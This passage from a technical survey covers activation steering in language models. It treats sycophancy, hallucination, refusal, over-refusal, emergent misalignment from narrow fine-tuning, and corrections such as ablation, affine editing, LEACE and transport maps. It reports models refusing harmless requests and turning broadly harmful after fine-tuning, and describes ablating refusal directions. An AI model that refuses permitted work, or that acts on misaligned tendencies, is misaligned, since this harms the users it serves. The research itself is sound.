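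*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) divides sycophancy in Gemma 2 9B more finely, into three modes: agreeing to preserve harmony, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. The model responded to 948 situations under a persona prompt for each mode and under a neutral prompt. From layer 14 onwards, a linear probe on the hidden states identified the mode without error. A language model that saw only the replies chose the correct condition out of five 57.8% of the time.

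The persona prompts alone could explain the probe's perfect accuracy, so the researchers repeated the test without personas, using situations designed to evoke each mode. The probe still reached 96.7%, but the situations differ in content, and the probe may have detected those differences.

The three modes also shared a dominant direction and differed mainly in smaller components. Adding a mode's own main directions to neutral hidden states reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for approval-seeking, 86% for harmony and 40% for conflict avoidance. After subtracting the effect of deleting random directions, deleting those main directions from sycophantic runs had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the whole layer. Jain and colleagues did not try to steer the model from one mode into another, so they showed that the modes differ geometrically but not whether they need separate corrections.

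There is also evidence that vectors with different directions can reduce the same behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered with vectors for roles such as a skeptic or a judge, which other researchers had computed without targeting sycophancy. According to Aamir and Bin Adil, the vectors for doubting and scrutinising roles achieved 68 to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built vector did, and preserved accuracy when the user was right. These vectors pointed in directions largely independent of the purpose-built vector's.

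### Hallucination: errors with and without knowledge

A model may give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but failed to produce it. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B into these two types. They collected six answers to each question, one by always taking the most probable token and five by sampling. They counted the fact as known if all six answers were correct and as unknown if none was. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between.

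They then asked the known questions again with a different introduction. Some introductions were deliberately odd, with typing errors or a timid persona, but others were ordinary instructions. When told to be truthful and meticulously accurate, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The models now answered 4 to 14% of known questions wrongly, depending on the model, the dataset and the introduction.

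For each type of error, Simhi and colleagues computed a vector from examples of that type and applied it at 48 attention heads to new errors of the same type. Steering corrected 13 to 21% of errors made when the model contained the relevant fact, but only 5 to 7% of those made when it did not, probably because a vector cannot supply a missing fact. The researchers used steering to check that they had sorted the errors correctly. The result shows that steering corrects one type more often than the other, but both types could still have the same direction. Testing whether the directions differ would require comparing the two vectors or applying each to the other type of error.

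The distinction matters for building a failure set. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, Llama knew the answers to 66.0% of questions and did not know the answers to 30.6%. Under ordinary instructions, it answered about 5% of the known ones incorrectly. Errors caused by missing knowledge would therefore outnumber errors made despite having the knowledge by about nine to one. A vector computed from all wrong answers would mostly reflect errors that steering can hardly correct, which instead call for looking the fact up or declining to answer, for example.

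Errors that a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge seem to have something in common. Different kinds of introduction caused errors on different questions. For any two kinds, only 29 to 47% of the questions that failed under either failed under both. Yet a linear probe trained on errors from one kind lost less than 5% in accuracy when it was tested on errors from another. This is evidence about detecting errors rather than steering away from them, but it suggests that a failure set need not include every wording that can trigger such an error. A failure set from one model is less likely to suit another, because the errors of two models overlapped by only 9 to 16% when both had the relevant knowledge.

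Sorting hallucinations by knowledge requires a theory of why they occur. Researchers can also cluster them by their hidden states and build a vector for each cluster, without knowing what the clusters mean.

### Refusal: eleven directions and one trade-off

A model may refuse a request that is harmful, lacks necessary information, or asks for something the model cannot do. It may also refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, which is called over-refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) divided refusals and similar responses into 11 categories and computed a vector for each. In Gemma 2 9B, vectors from different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling noise cannot explain these differences, because vectors from different samples of the same category had average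 cosines of 0.96 to 0.99.

Adding the vectors to the hidden states had much the same effect on the refusal rate for each vector, although geometry alone suggests that refusal needs many corrections. The table gives the lowest and highest refusal rates among the 11 vectors in Gemma, on 200 prompts, half of which called for refusal.

| Steering strength | Refusal where warranted | Refusal of harmless prompts |
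|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

The similarity at strength 100 means little, because any vector that makes a model refuse almost everything will give these numbers. At strengths 30 and 60, the vectors differ widely in over-refusal, mainly because some take effect at lower strengths than others. A matched-effect comparison removes this difference by using strengths at which two vectors cause equally many warranted refusals. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the vector from requests for help with crimes at strength 0.5 and the vector from incomplete requests at strength 1.0 both led the model to refuse 46% of the prompts that warranted refusal and 30% of the harmless ones. Other pairs match less closely, with over-refusal rates that differ by several points.

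Simple geometry shows how vectors with a cosine of 0.5 can have the same effect. Suppose that each category's vector is the sum of a common part c and a part sᵢ specific to that category. If all these parts are equally long and at right angles to one another, any two of the vectors have the cosine

‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖s‖²) = 0.5,

where ‖s‖ is the length of each specific part. If the decision to refuse depends only on c, the vectors are interchangeable as far as that decision is concerned.

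Joad and colleagues found a similar structure with sparse autoencoders. For each of 11 categories, they listed the 1,000 features most strongly associated with refusal. At each of three layers, almost 900 features appeared on all 11 lists. Some of this overlap may arise because ten of the categories were contrasted with the same pool of harmless prompts.

The specific parts seem to affect how the model refuses. In Gemma, steering with the vector from requests that treat the model as a person made every refusal cite the model's nature or abilities. With the vector from incomplete requests, 76% of refusals treated the request as unclear, and with most of the safety vectors, refusals mainly cited harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat, and each figure comes from only 25 prompts. Although the 11 vectors have different directions, these results give no reason to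 use all of them if only the refusal rate matters.

This result is the main counterexample to the idea that several directions require several corrections, but it concerns steering towards refusal, whereas repairing over-refusal means steering away from it, and only for harmless requests. The vectors were less interchangeable when Joad and colleagues removed them. After they removed the direction for safety refusals, the model still declined about 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. A vector that contrasts wrongly refused harmless requests with answered ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the vector for warranted refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) likewise describe refusal as depending on several independent directions, which together form a cone.

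In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied over-refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. The model sometimes declines to translate a sentence or judge its sentiment because the sentence mentions something violent. The direction of these mistaken refusals varied with the task, and the average of these directions had a cosine of 0.41 with the direction for warranted refusals. A correction along the general refusal direction reduced warranted refusals more than mistaken ones. A correction specific to each task eliminated the mistaken refusals and preserved more of the warranted ones.

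In this case a single vector fails because it also changes behaviour that should stay, and the over-refusal rate alone would not reveal this. The evidence covers one model and a handful of tasks with standard wordings. Maskey and colleagues also note that their harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so some of the apparent separation between the two types of refusal may reflect differences in the text.

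### Emergent misalignment: one direction or several?

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow fine-tuning. A model trained to write insecure code or give bad medical advice may begin to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed misalignment directions for models fine-tuned on different datasets and found that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. This suggested that a single correction might work regardless of how the misalignment arose.

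In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the agreement depends on the format of the training data. They repeated the comparison with more varied datasets, including versions of the same material rewritten as programming tasks.

| Model | Fine-tuning data behind the two directions | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice; risky financial advice | 0.77 |
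| Olmo 3.1 32B | Risky financial advice; insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice; insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice; unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice; the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice; aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

The most informative comparison is between medical advice and the same content written as code, because only the format changes. Datasets written as advice or ordinary chat produced similar directions even when their subjects had little in common.

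The researchers also tried to correct one model by removing another model's misalignment direction. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers to 4.48% of test questions. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, while removing the direction from the insecure-code model increased it to 15.28%. The two directions were almost at a right angle, so we would expect removing the second not to help, but the increase is harder to explain. Removing some other direction that the model uses might also have raised the rate, and these three conditions don't test that.

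*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) looks for the source of the misbehaviour in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, and finds more in common across domains. Nadaf ran the same response through Qwen2.5 14B twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious, so the difference in hidden states reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this in four domains, including code, and summarised the differences in each domain by four directions. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical, while chance would give less than 0.001.

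When Nadaf removed this persona subspace from the hidden states throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace's direction to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Three models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets also shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for a random baseline.

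These findings conflict less with those of Li and colleagues than they seem to. The three models were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice, and the advice format also gave high cosines in Li and colleagues' study. The subspace analysis included code through persona prompts given to the original model. Finding that code shares a persona subspace with the other domains does not show that a model fine-tuned on insecure code misbehaves along the same direction as one fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

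The persona subspace also worked much better for prevention than for repair. Removing it while an already misaligned model generated text eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may depend on other directions, or the removal may have been too weak. With prevention, the fine-tuned model no longer gave even the bad advice it had been trained to give. The intervention may have kept the model from learning that advice at all, instead of only stopping the training from causing broader misalignment. All of Nadaf's measurements come from one model.

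A steering direction has a reasonable chance of transferring to a misaligned model if it comes from models trained on similar data. If their training data had a different format, the direction could be useless or, as in Olmo, harmful.

### Three claims to keep apart

The statement that a failure "is not one thing" can mean any of three claims, which require different evidence:

1. **The sub-types are distinct in geometry.** Vectors computed for each sub-type differ in direction by more than vectors from two samples of the same sub-type.
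2. **They are distinct in effect.** Each vector changes its own sub-type much more than the others, in a test where every behaviour has room to rise and fall.
3. **They need distinct corrections.** On new inputs, separate corrections remove more of the failure, or do less damage, than the best single vector at its best strength.

The refusal vectors show that steering vectors can point in different directions and still have similar effects. Similar directions don't guarantee the same effect either, because if two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.84, each has a component of length 0.54 at a right angle to the other, and later layers could respond to that component. Gemma's two sycophancy vectors can be treated as interchangeable mainly because each one steered both sub-types, with their cosine as supporting evidence.

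Distinct effects do not always require distinct corrections. If praise and sycophantic agreement have independent directions, the sum of their two vectors is still one fixed vector, and subtracting it from every hidden state would reduce both behaviours. A difference-of-means vector computed from a mixed set of failures has a similar effect. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite Nora Belrose's result that such a vector overlaps with every direction that could linearly encode the labelled behaviour, and use it to explain why general sycophancy vectors work although sycophancy has separable parts.

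Separate corrections are needed when a shift that fixes one sub-type of a failure damages something else. In the extreme case, two contexts need opposite shifts. Perhaps more often, the shift damages a desirable behaviour, such as agreeing with true claims or refusing harmful requests.

Few of these studies directly compare one correction with several. Baez and colleagues found that separate vectors outperformed a single vector by 2 and 7 percentage points in Llama, after they chose the best strengths for each sub-type. Maskey and colleagues found a clearer advantage, but their correction depends on identifying the task. That was easy in their experiment because every task had its own standard wording, and a linear probe reached 99% accuracy by layer 6. Users' requests have no standard wording, and choosing the wrong correction could do more harm than using a general one.

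## What does an affine correction add to a plain vector?

Directional ablation sets every hidden state's component along the difference-of-means vector to zero. Zero is a sensible target only if it means that the behaviour is absent. Marshall and colleagues argue that it usually doesn't, because typical hidden states often lie far from the zero vector and most behaviours have some normal level other than "none". Suppose failing states average 34 along the vector and failure-free states average 30. Ablation moves a typical failure-free state by 30 units, although the two averages are only 4 units apart, and the state may end up in a region that the model's states never normally occupy.

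Affine concept editing measures the behaviour from a reference point other than zero. It uses the same examples as a plain vector and needs only one extra number.

### Deriving the edit

Let r⁺ be the mean of the failure set, r⁻ the mean of the contrast set, and proj(x) = (x · r̂) r̂ the part of x along r. The derivation has four steps.

1. Choose a reference point v₀ and describe each state v by its displacement from that point. The amount of the behaviour in v is then a = (v − v₀) · r / ‖r‖², which is 0 at the reference point.
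2. Replace this amount with a chosen value α, and leave everything at right angles to r unchanged: v' = v − proj(v) + proj(v₀) + αr.
3. Require α = 0 to reproduce the average level of the contrast set. This gives proj(v₀) = proj(r⁻).
4. Require α = 1 to reproduce the average level of the failure set. Then proj(r⁻) + r = proj(r⁺), and because r lies along the line through the two means, r = r⁺ − r⁻.

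The finished edit is

v' = v − proj(v) + proj(r⁻) + αr.

The fourth step again depends on the length of r, which ablation ignores. The table shows the edits applied to two states in a single coordinate, with a failure mean of 5 and a contrast mean of 1, so r is 4.

| Edit | State at 4 | State at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract r | 0 | 3 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation, then add r | 4 | 4 |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | 1 | 1 |
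| Affine edit, α = 1 | 5 | 5 |

Subtracting r moves the first state too far and the second not far enough. Ablation moves both states 1 unit too far, while the affine edit moves them to the contrast set's average. Arditi and colleagues (2024) had already tried the edit in the third row to restore a behaviour after ablation. That edit reaches 4 instead of 5 because it starts from zero.

The affine edit is ablation followed by the addition of a fixed vector. With this r, adding 0.25r after ablation gives 1, and adding 1.25r gives 5, so a researcher could find the same settings by trial and error. The derivation makes the search unnecessary and gives α a meaning. The affine edit removes exactly the same information as ablation, because adding the same vector to every state doesn't change the differences between them.

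Unlike a general affine map, which has millions of entries, this one is fully determined by r and the position of r⁻ along r, so it is almost as hard to overfit as a plain vector. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes other affine maps that serve different purposes, such as changing the facts a model associates with an entity or transferring a steering vector to another model.

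### Control and coherence in the refusal tests

Marshall and colleagues call control standardised if α alone determines how strongly a model shows a behaviour, whatever the prompt, so that the behaviour is absent at α = 0 and present at α = 1. They tested this on refusal in ten open-weight models, using harmful and harmless prompts from two public collections. They edited the residual stream at every token position, at the output of one layer near the middle of each model, so that no information in the stream could bypass the edit. Llama 3 70B then judged whether each response was a refusal.

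One harmless prompt asked for five things to keep in mind when considering a career change. With the affine edit, Llama 3 8B answered at α = 0 and refused at α = 1, saying it couldn't give personal advice. Plain addition had the same effect on this prompt. The methods differ in whether harmful and harmless prompts get the same treatment at the same α. A sweep over many values of α is better evidence of this difference than α = 0 alone, where addition leaves the model unedited. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rates for the two kinds of prompt were closer together with the affine edit than with addition, and nearly coincided at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5. The affine edit also improved control in the other models, although in some of them refusal was hard to control fully with any method.

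The best settings lie slightly outside the range from 0 to 1, so the derivation is only approximately right in practice. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the vectors may be flawed or that ablation may not remove all the information. The mismatch may also arise because they computed r at the last token of each prompt but applied the edit at every token, and the difference between the two sets may have a different direction at other positions.

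The evidence on coherence comes from a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. Ablation reduced its output to digits and fragments of words, while the affine edit produced readable sentences. The researchers inspected the hidden states and found that ablation was too strong an intervention in this model but not in Llama 2. We would expect this if the failure-free states were far from zero, as in the example with means of 30 and 34. The result supports using a reference point, but it concerns one model, and the published illustration is a single prompt.

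*Centered Ablation* (2026) criticises the method for having only a geometric motivation and no criterion for which models need the offset. One possible criterion is the distance of r⁻ from zero along the line, divided by the length of r. This ratio is 7.5 in the example with means of 30 and 34, and 0.25 in the table above. Marshall and colleagues did not report it for their ten models.

Marshall and colleagues also chose each layer by looking at the steered outputs, since a poor choice had no effect or produced nonsense, and this could have favoured the new method. They tested only refusal, a behaviour for which uniform control is easy to mistake for repair. A model that refuses to give career advice is no longer distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones, as it should. They accept that vector addition may suit someone who wants to bias a model towards a behaviour without controlling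 it completely.

### LEACE: erasing a concept with the least change

Ablation and the affine edit both remove the component along r, but neither accounts for how that component varies with the rest of the hidden state. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest edit after which no linear classifier can detect a concept. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean. It makes intuitive sense that equal means prevent detection, because a linear classifier's average score for a class is its score at the class mean, so classes with the same mean get the same average score.

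Many edits make the means equal, including the useless one that sends every state to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine map that does so with the smallest average squared movement. It works in five steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean μ of all states.
2. Whiten the result, which means rescaling the cloud of states so that it varies equally in every direction and its coordinates are uncorrelated.
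3. Find each state's component along the direction that separates the class means in this whitened space.
4. Undo the whitening of that component.
5. Subtract it from the original state.

For two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, these steps reduce to

v' = v − [r · Σ⁻¹(v − μ) / (r · Σ⁻¹r)] r.

LEACE also moves states only along r, but the distance depends on the whole state. In effect, it uses linear regression to predict the component along r from the state's other coordinates, then subtracts only the prediction error.

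In the earlier example, the class means along r are 5 and 1. If both sets have equally many examples, the overall mean is 3. Suppose a second coordinate measures formality, which averages 0 in both sets, and each extra unit of formality tends to come with one extra unit along r. LEACE moves a state at 7 with a formality of 2 to 5, and a state at 4 with a formality of 0 to 3. This preserves the 2-unit difference that formality predicts, whereas the affine edit at α = 0 would move both states to 1.

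Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that ablation is equivalent to LEACE if the hidden states have a mean of zero and an identity covariance matrix. When the mean is not zero, ablation uses the wrong zero point, and when the coordinates are correlated, it ignores the correlations. Affine concept editing corrects the zero point but still ignores the correlations.

Some erasers damage a model more than removing the concept requires. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE and an older eraser, which has no offset and ignores correlations, to remove all linear information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of seven language models. LLaMA 7B's text-prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with the older method, while erasing random directions made no difference. The older method did more damage in all seven models. Both methods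 leave nothing about the concept that a linear classifier can detect, so this is close to a matched-effect comparison. It can't separate the benefit of the offset from that of accounting for correlations, because LEACE adds both.

### Why an erased state is not a corrected one

LEACE leaves the average state at the overall mean. In the example, this is 3, halfway between the failure and contrast means. If 90% of the examples had been failures, it would be 4.6, close to the failure mean. After erasure, a linear classifier can't tell which set a state came from, but the state won't necessarily resemble one from the contrast set.

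Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, explain the practical risk with toxicity. A model that can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text has no way to avoid the toxic kind, and might produce more of it. For steering, they therefore change only the states that show the unwanted behaviour and aim for the mean of the others. The affine map that achieves this with the least movement turns out to be subtraction of r. (They also derive a version that matches the spread of the two sets.)

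This is a strong argument for the plain vector, but it assumes that someone knows which states are failing. The affine edit needs no such labels, because it computes each state's shift from the state itself. Labels also simplify erasure. When they are known, the least-change eraser in an EleutherAI post on LEACE shifts each class by a fixed amount. For two classes, it moves them in opposite directions along r until their means are equal.

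Erasing a concept can also fail to correct a model's behaviour when a later component is retrained on the edited representations. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model, and tested a classifier that predicts each person's profession. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised the correct profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. Steering usually leaves the later layers unchanged, so it avoids this problem. But the experiment shows that a difference in outcomes can remain even when no linear classifier can detect the concept.

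Marshall and colleagues replaced ablation with LEACE in their refusal edit. In these preliminary experiments, LEACE did not make control more uniform and in many cases made the results worse. They don't explain why, but one possibility is estimation error, because the covariance matrix of states with 4,096 numbers has 8.4 million distinct entries. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 examples to estimate their covariance matrix. With a noisy estimate, LEACE would preserve some accidental correlations and remove the wrong amount from individual states.

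Neither method replaces r. *Diff-in-Means Concept Editing Is Worst-Case Optimal* (Belrose, 2023) gives a reason to keep it. If a linear readout predicts the labels better than a constant guess, moving a state along r always shifts that readout the intended way, even if the labels don't quite match the concept the model uses. For any other direction, some such readout would move the wrong way. The guarantee depends on the later layers using the concept roughly linearly. Vennemeyer and colleagues used the same result to explain why general sycophancy vectors work.

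### Tests on other behaviours

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) is the main later test of affine concept editing, and it covers bias and hallucination as well as refusal. It measures effectiveness as the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closed, and side effects as the typical change on benchmarks for other behaviours. The table gives effectiveness divided by side effects. Higher is better, and a negative value means the target behaviour got worse.

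| Behaviour and method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, affine edit | 5.96 | 7.91 | 9.68 |
| Refusal, ablation | no value | 6.70 | 4.62 |
| Hallucination, affine edit | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| Hallucination, ablation | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Bias, affine edit | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| Bias, ablation | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |

The affine edit has a better ratio than ablation for refusal wherever both methods have a ratio, but ablation's is better for bias in all three models. For hallucination, the affine edit is clearly better only in Qwen.

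Siu and colleagues' results don't show that the reference point helps with refusal and hurts with bias, because the two methods differed in more than the offset. They applied the affine edit at a single layer, but applied ablation at the input of every layer and at the outputs of the components inside it. They also ran the affine edit without an adjustable strength, in effect at α = 0, although Marshall and colleagues had found that slightly negative values worked better. For hallucination, the reference point is in doubt. Siu and colleagues describe using incorrect answers as the negative side of the pairs and the negative mean as the affine edit's reference. Taken literally, this would set every state to the average level of a wrong answer. A fair test would use the same layers for both methods and change only the offset.

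Gaintseva and colleagues tested other affine edits on toxicity in Llama 2 7B Chat, using prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Their baseline subtracts β times the state's component along r, so β = 1 removes the component and larger values reverse its sign. A version of LEACE does the same around the overall mean and accounts for correlations. MidSteer uses the smallest affine map that replaces one concept with another, here toxicity with helpfulness. It estimates how toxic a state is in much the same way as LEACE, then moves the state along the line from the toxicity direction to the helpfulness direction.

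| Method, at β = 5 | Toxicity (lower is better) | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Baseline | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE version | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

Here an affine correction clearly helps with something other than refusal. The LEACE version reduced toxicity a little without the baseline's damage to unrelated concepts, whereas Marshall and colleagues had poor results with LEACE. MidSteer reduced toxicity much more but did not make the model more helpful. However, the comparison omits plain addition and affine concept editing, and a strength of 5 goes well beyond ablation. At a strength of 3, the baseline did far less damage to unrelated concepts (a score of 8.45) but barely changed toxicity (0.369).

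MidSteer can also overshoot. Gaintseva and colleagues used it in the same model to replace dogs with cats in its answers. At a strength of 2, answers to prompts about dogs scored 7.7 out of 10 for being about cats, and answers to prompts about wolves still scored 8.4 for being about wolves. At a strength of 5, the wolf score dropped to 4.6, and cats appeared in answers to the wolf prompts too.

### What a single line still can't fix

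All of these edits except MidSteer move states along r, and MidSteer, for one pair of concepts, moves them along one other line. This limits which failures they can repair. In the earlier example, failing states need a shift of (2, 0) in one context and (0, 2) in the other. If all healthy states are at the same point, the affine edit moves both kinds of failing state by (1, 1), as the best constant vector does, so it leaves the same errors.

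If two contexts, mixed 60/40, need shifts of (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the affine edit repairs both completely because it moves each state to the healthy value from either side. A constant vector has to move one group the wrong way. An affine correction can therefore handle failures that differ in size or sign along one line. In an exact 50/50 mix, however, the shifts cancel, so r is zero and the edit has no line to follow. In Braun's 36 datasets, the paired differences varied mainly in direction, which an edit along r can't correct.

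The edit also removes differences along the line that are unrelated to the failure. With a contrast mean of 1, a healthy state at −1 moves up to 1 and so shows more of the unwanted behaviour than before. The harm could be greater for sycophancy, because agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones share almost the same direction in the early layers of Qwen3 30B. An affine edit there would set both kinds of agreement to the same level.

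## What does matching the whole distribution add?

Subtracting the difference-of-means vector r keeps the shape of the cloud of failing states, while the affine edit removes all its spread along r. A third option is to map the failing cloud onto the healthy one so that both position and spread match. Optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, provides such a map.

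### Matching a mean and a spread

Suppose that, along one coordinate, the failure set follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The contrast set follows one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The optimal transport map is

T(x) = 1 + 0.5(x − 5).

It takes a state's distance from the failure mean, halves it, and adds the result to the contrast mean.

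| Edit | State at 3 | State at 5 | State at 7 | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract r | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Transport map | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The states at 3 and 7 start one standard deviation from their own set's mean. After the plain shift, they are two of the contrast set's standard deviations from its mean, where few healthy states lie. After transport, they are one standard deviation away, as before.

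Other maps, such as 1 − 0.5(x − 5), produce the same final distribution as T. This one reverses the order of the states, and its average squared movement is 25, compared with 17 for T. In one dimension, the map with the smallest average squared movement always preserves order, so it sends the lowest tenth of failing states to the lowest tenth of healthy states, and so on. The plain shift has an average squared movement of 16, so matching the spread as well adds only 1.

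The map is meant only for failing states. It would move an average healthy state from 1 to −1. The plain shift would do more harm by moving it to −3, while the affine edit would leave it at 1.

### Two optimal corrections

With many coordinates, the covariance matrix takes the place of the standard deviation. Singh and colleagues looked for the affine map x → Wx + b that moves failing states by the smallest average squared distance under each of two requirements.

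If the moved states only have to match the mean of the contrast set, the best map subtracts r from every state. Matching the mean requires an average movement of −r, and any variation around that average would increase the mean squared distance the states move.

If the covariance has to match as well, write F for the covariance of the failure set and C for that of the contrast set. The solution is then

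W = F^(−1/2) · (F^(1/2) · C · F^(1/2))^(1/2) · F^(−1/2),

b = (contrast mean) − W · (failure mean).

The power 1/2 stands for a matrix square root, which plays the part of a standard deviation, and the power −1/2 for its inverse. The factors act from right to left:

1. F^(−1/2) whitens the failing cloud.
2. The square root of the bracket stretches the whitened cloud into the shape that the contrast cloud would have after multiplication by F^(1/2).
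3. The remaining F^(−1/2) undoes that multiplication, which leaves a cloud with covariance C.

A shorter formula, C^(1/2) · F^(−1/2), also produces covariance C, but it usually rotates the states as well, which moves them farther. The longer formula only stretches and squeezes them along perpendicular axes. In the example above, F is 4 and C is 1, so W is ½ · √(2 · 1 · 2) · ½ = ½.

Singh and colleagues point out that this is also the optimal transport map between two Gaussian distributions, a result that Knott and Smith published in 1984. For clouds of any other shape, the map matches the mean and covariance but not the rest of the distribution. Some methods therefore divide each cloud into clusters and transport between the clusters.

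When F equals C, the bracket reduces to F squared and W becomes the identity matrix, leaving only the subtraction of r. Makarov (2026) notes in *One Vector or Many?* that the difference of means is already the optimal map between two Gaussians with equal covariances. If the two clouds differ only in position, a richer transport map cannot improve on a single vector. A researcher can check whether this condition holds before choosing a method, although estimating a covariance takes many more examples than estimating a mean.

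When the shapes differ, the Gaussian map can repair failures that no shift can. In the earlier example, failing states need a correction of (2, 0) in one context and (0, 2) in the other. If all healthy states lie close to (0, 0), the failing ones lie close to (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The failing cloud is therefore stretched along the line joining these points, while the healthy cloud is compact. The map squeezes the failing cloud along that line and brings both groups close to (0, 0). This works because failing states from the two contexts start in different places, and no function of the hidden state could separate them if they started in the same place.

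### Covariance matching in practice

Singh and colleagues compared the two corrections on gender bias in predicting professions from short biographies, a task like the one in the LEACE experiment. They moved the states of men's biographies towards those of women's, using a small neural network with 96.8% accuracy to select which states to move, and trained the classifier on the result. The table shows the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted the right profession.

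| Model | No correction | LEACE | Mean matched | Mean and covariance matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

Matching the covariance reduced the gap most in every model, and accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The classifier was trained on the edited states, a setting in which much of the bias had returned after LEACE erasure. The improvement may be partly because states no longer clustered by gender. About 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, as expected by chance.

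Covariance matching made no such difference when Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to judge the sentiment of tweets, varying how often the tweets in African-American English were positive. The more unevenly sentiment was split between dialects in the training data, the more the classifiers' errors differed between dialects. Both corrections removed this dependence about equally well.

To reduce toxicity, Singh and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large as it continued 10,000 harmless prompts, changing only states that were closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. The share of completions that a classifier judged toxic fell from 25% to 16% with mean matching and to 9% with covariance matching. But the text also became less natural, and its perplexity, which measures how badly another model predicts it, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with mean matching and to 30.7 with covariance matching.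 Part of covariance matching's advantage may come from intervening more strongly, because the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger mean shift could have reached 9% at the same perplexity. DExperts, an older method that needs fine-tuned models, reached 2% at a perplexity of 27.2. Singh and colleagues suspect that their maps did less well because they were fitted to the last token of complete comments but applied at every step of writing.

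### A separate map for each coordinate

Fitting the full matrix W means estimating millions of entries. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, avoid it by treating each coordinate as a one-dimensional problem. Their method, Activation Transport or AcT, first averages the activations over the tokens of each sentence. For each coordinate it then

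1. sorts the values from the failure set, and separately those from the contrast set,
2. pairs the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on,
3. fits a straight line through the pairs by least squares.

The slope of this line is the covariance of the paired values divided by the variance of the failing values. In the opening example that is 2/4, or 0.5. (The formula printed in the original paper divides by the variance of the healthy values, which would give a slope of 2 and widen the cloud. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, give the correct version.)

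AcT needs two numbers per coordinate, a slope and a shift, or 8,192 in total for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. But it ignores correlations between coordinates. If two coordinates rise and fall together in healthy states but not in failing ones, AcT can give each the right spread and still leave them uncorrelated.

AcT usually acts at many layers, and a correction at one layer changes the input to the next. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues therefore fit the maps one layer at a time, running the model with the earlier maps in place before fitting the next. When AcT is used to remove a behaviour, the maps change only values within the range seen in the failure set.

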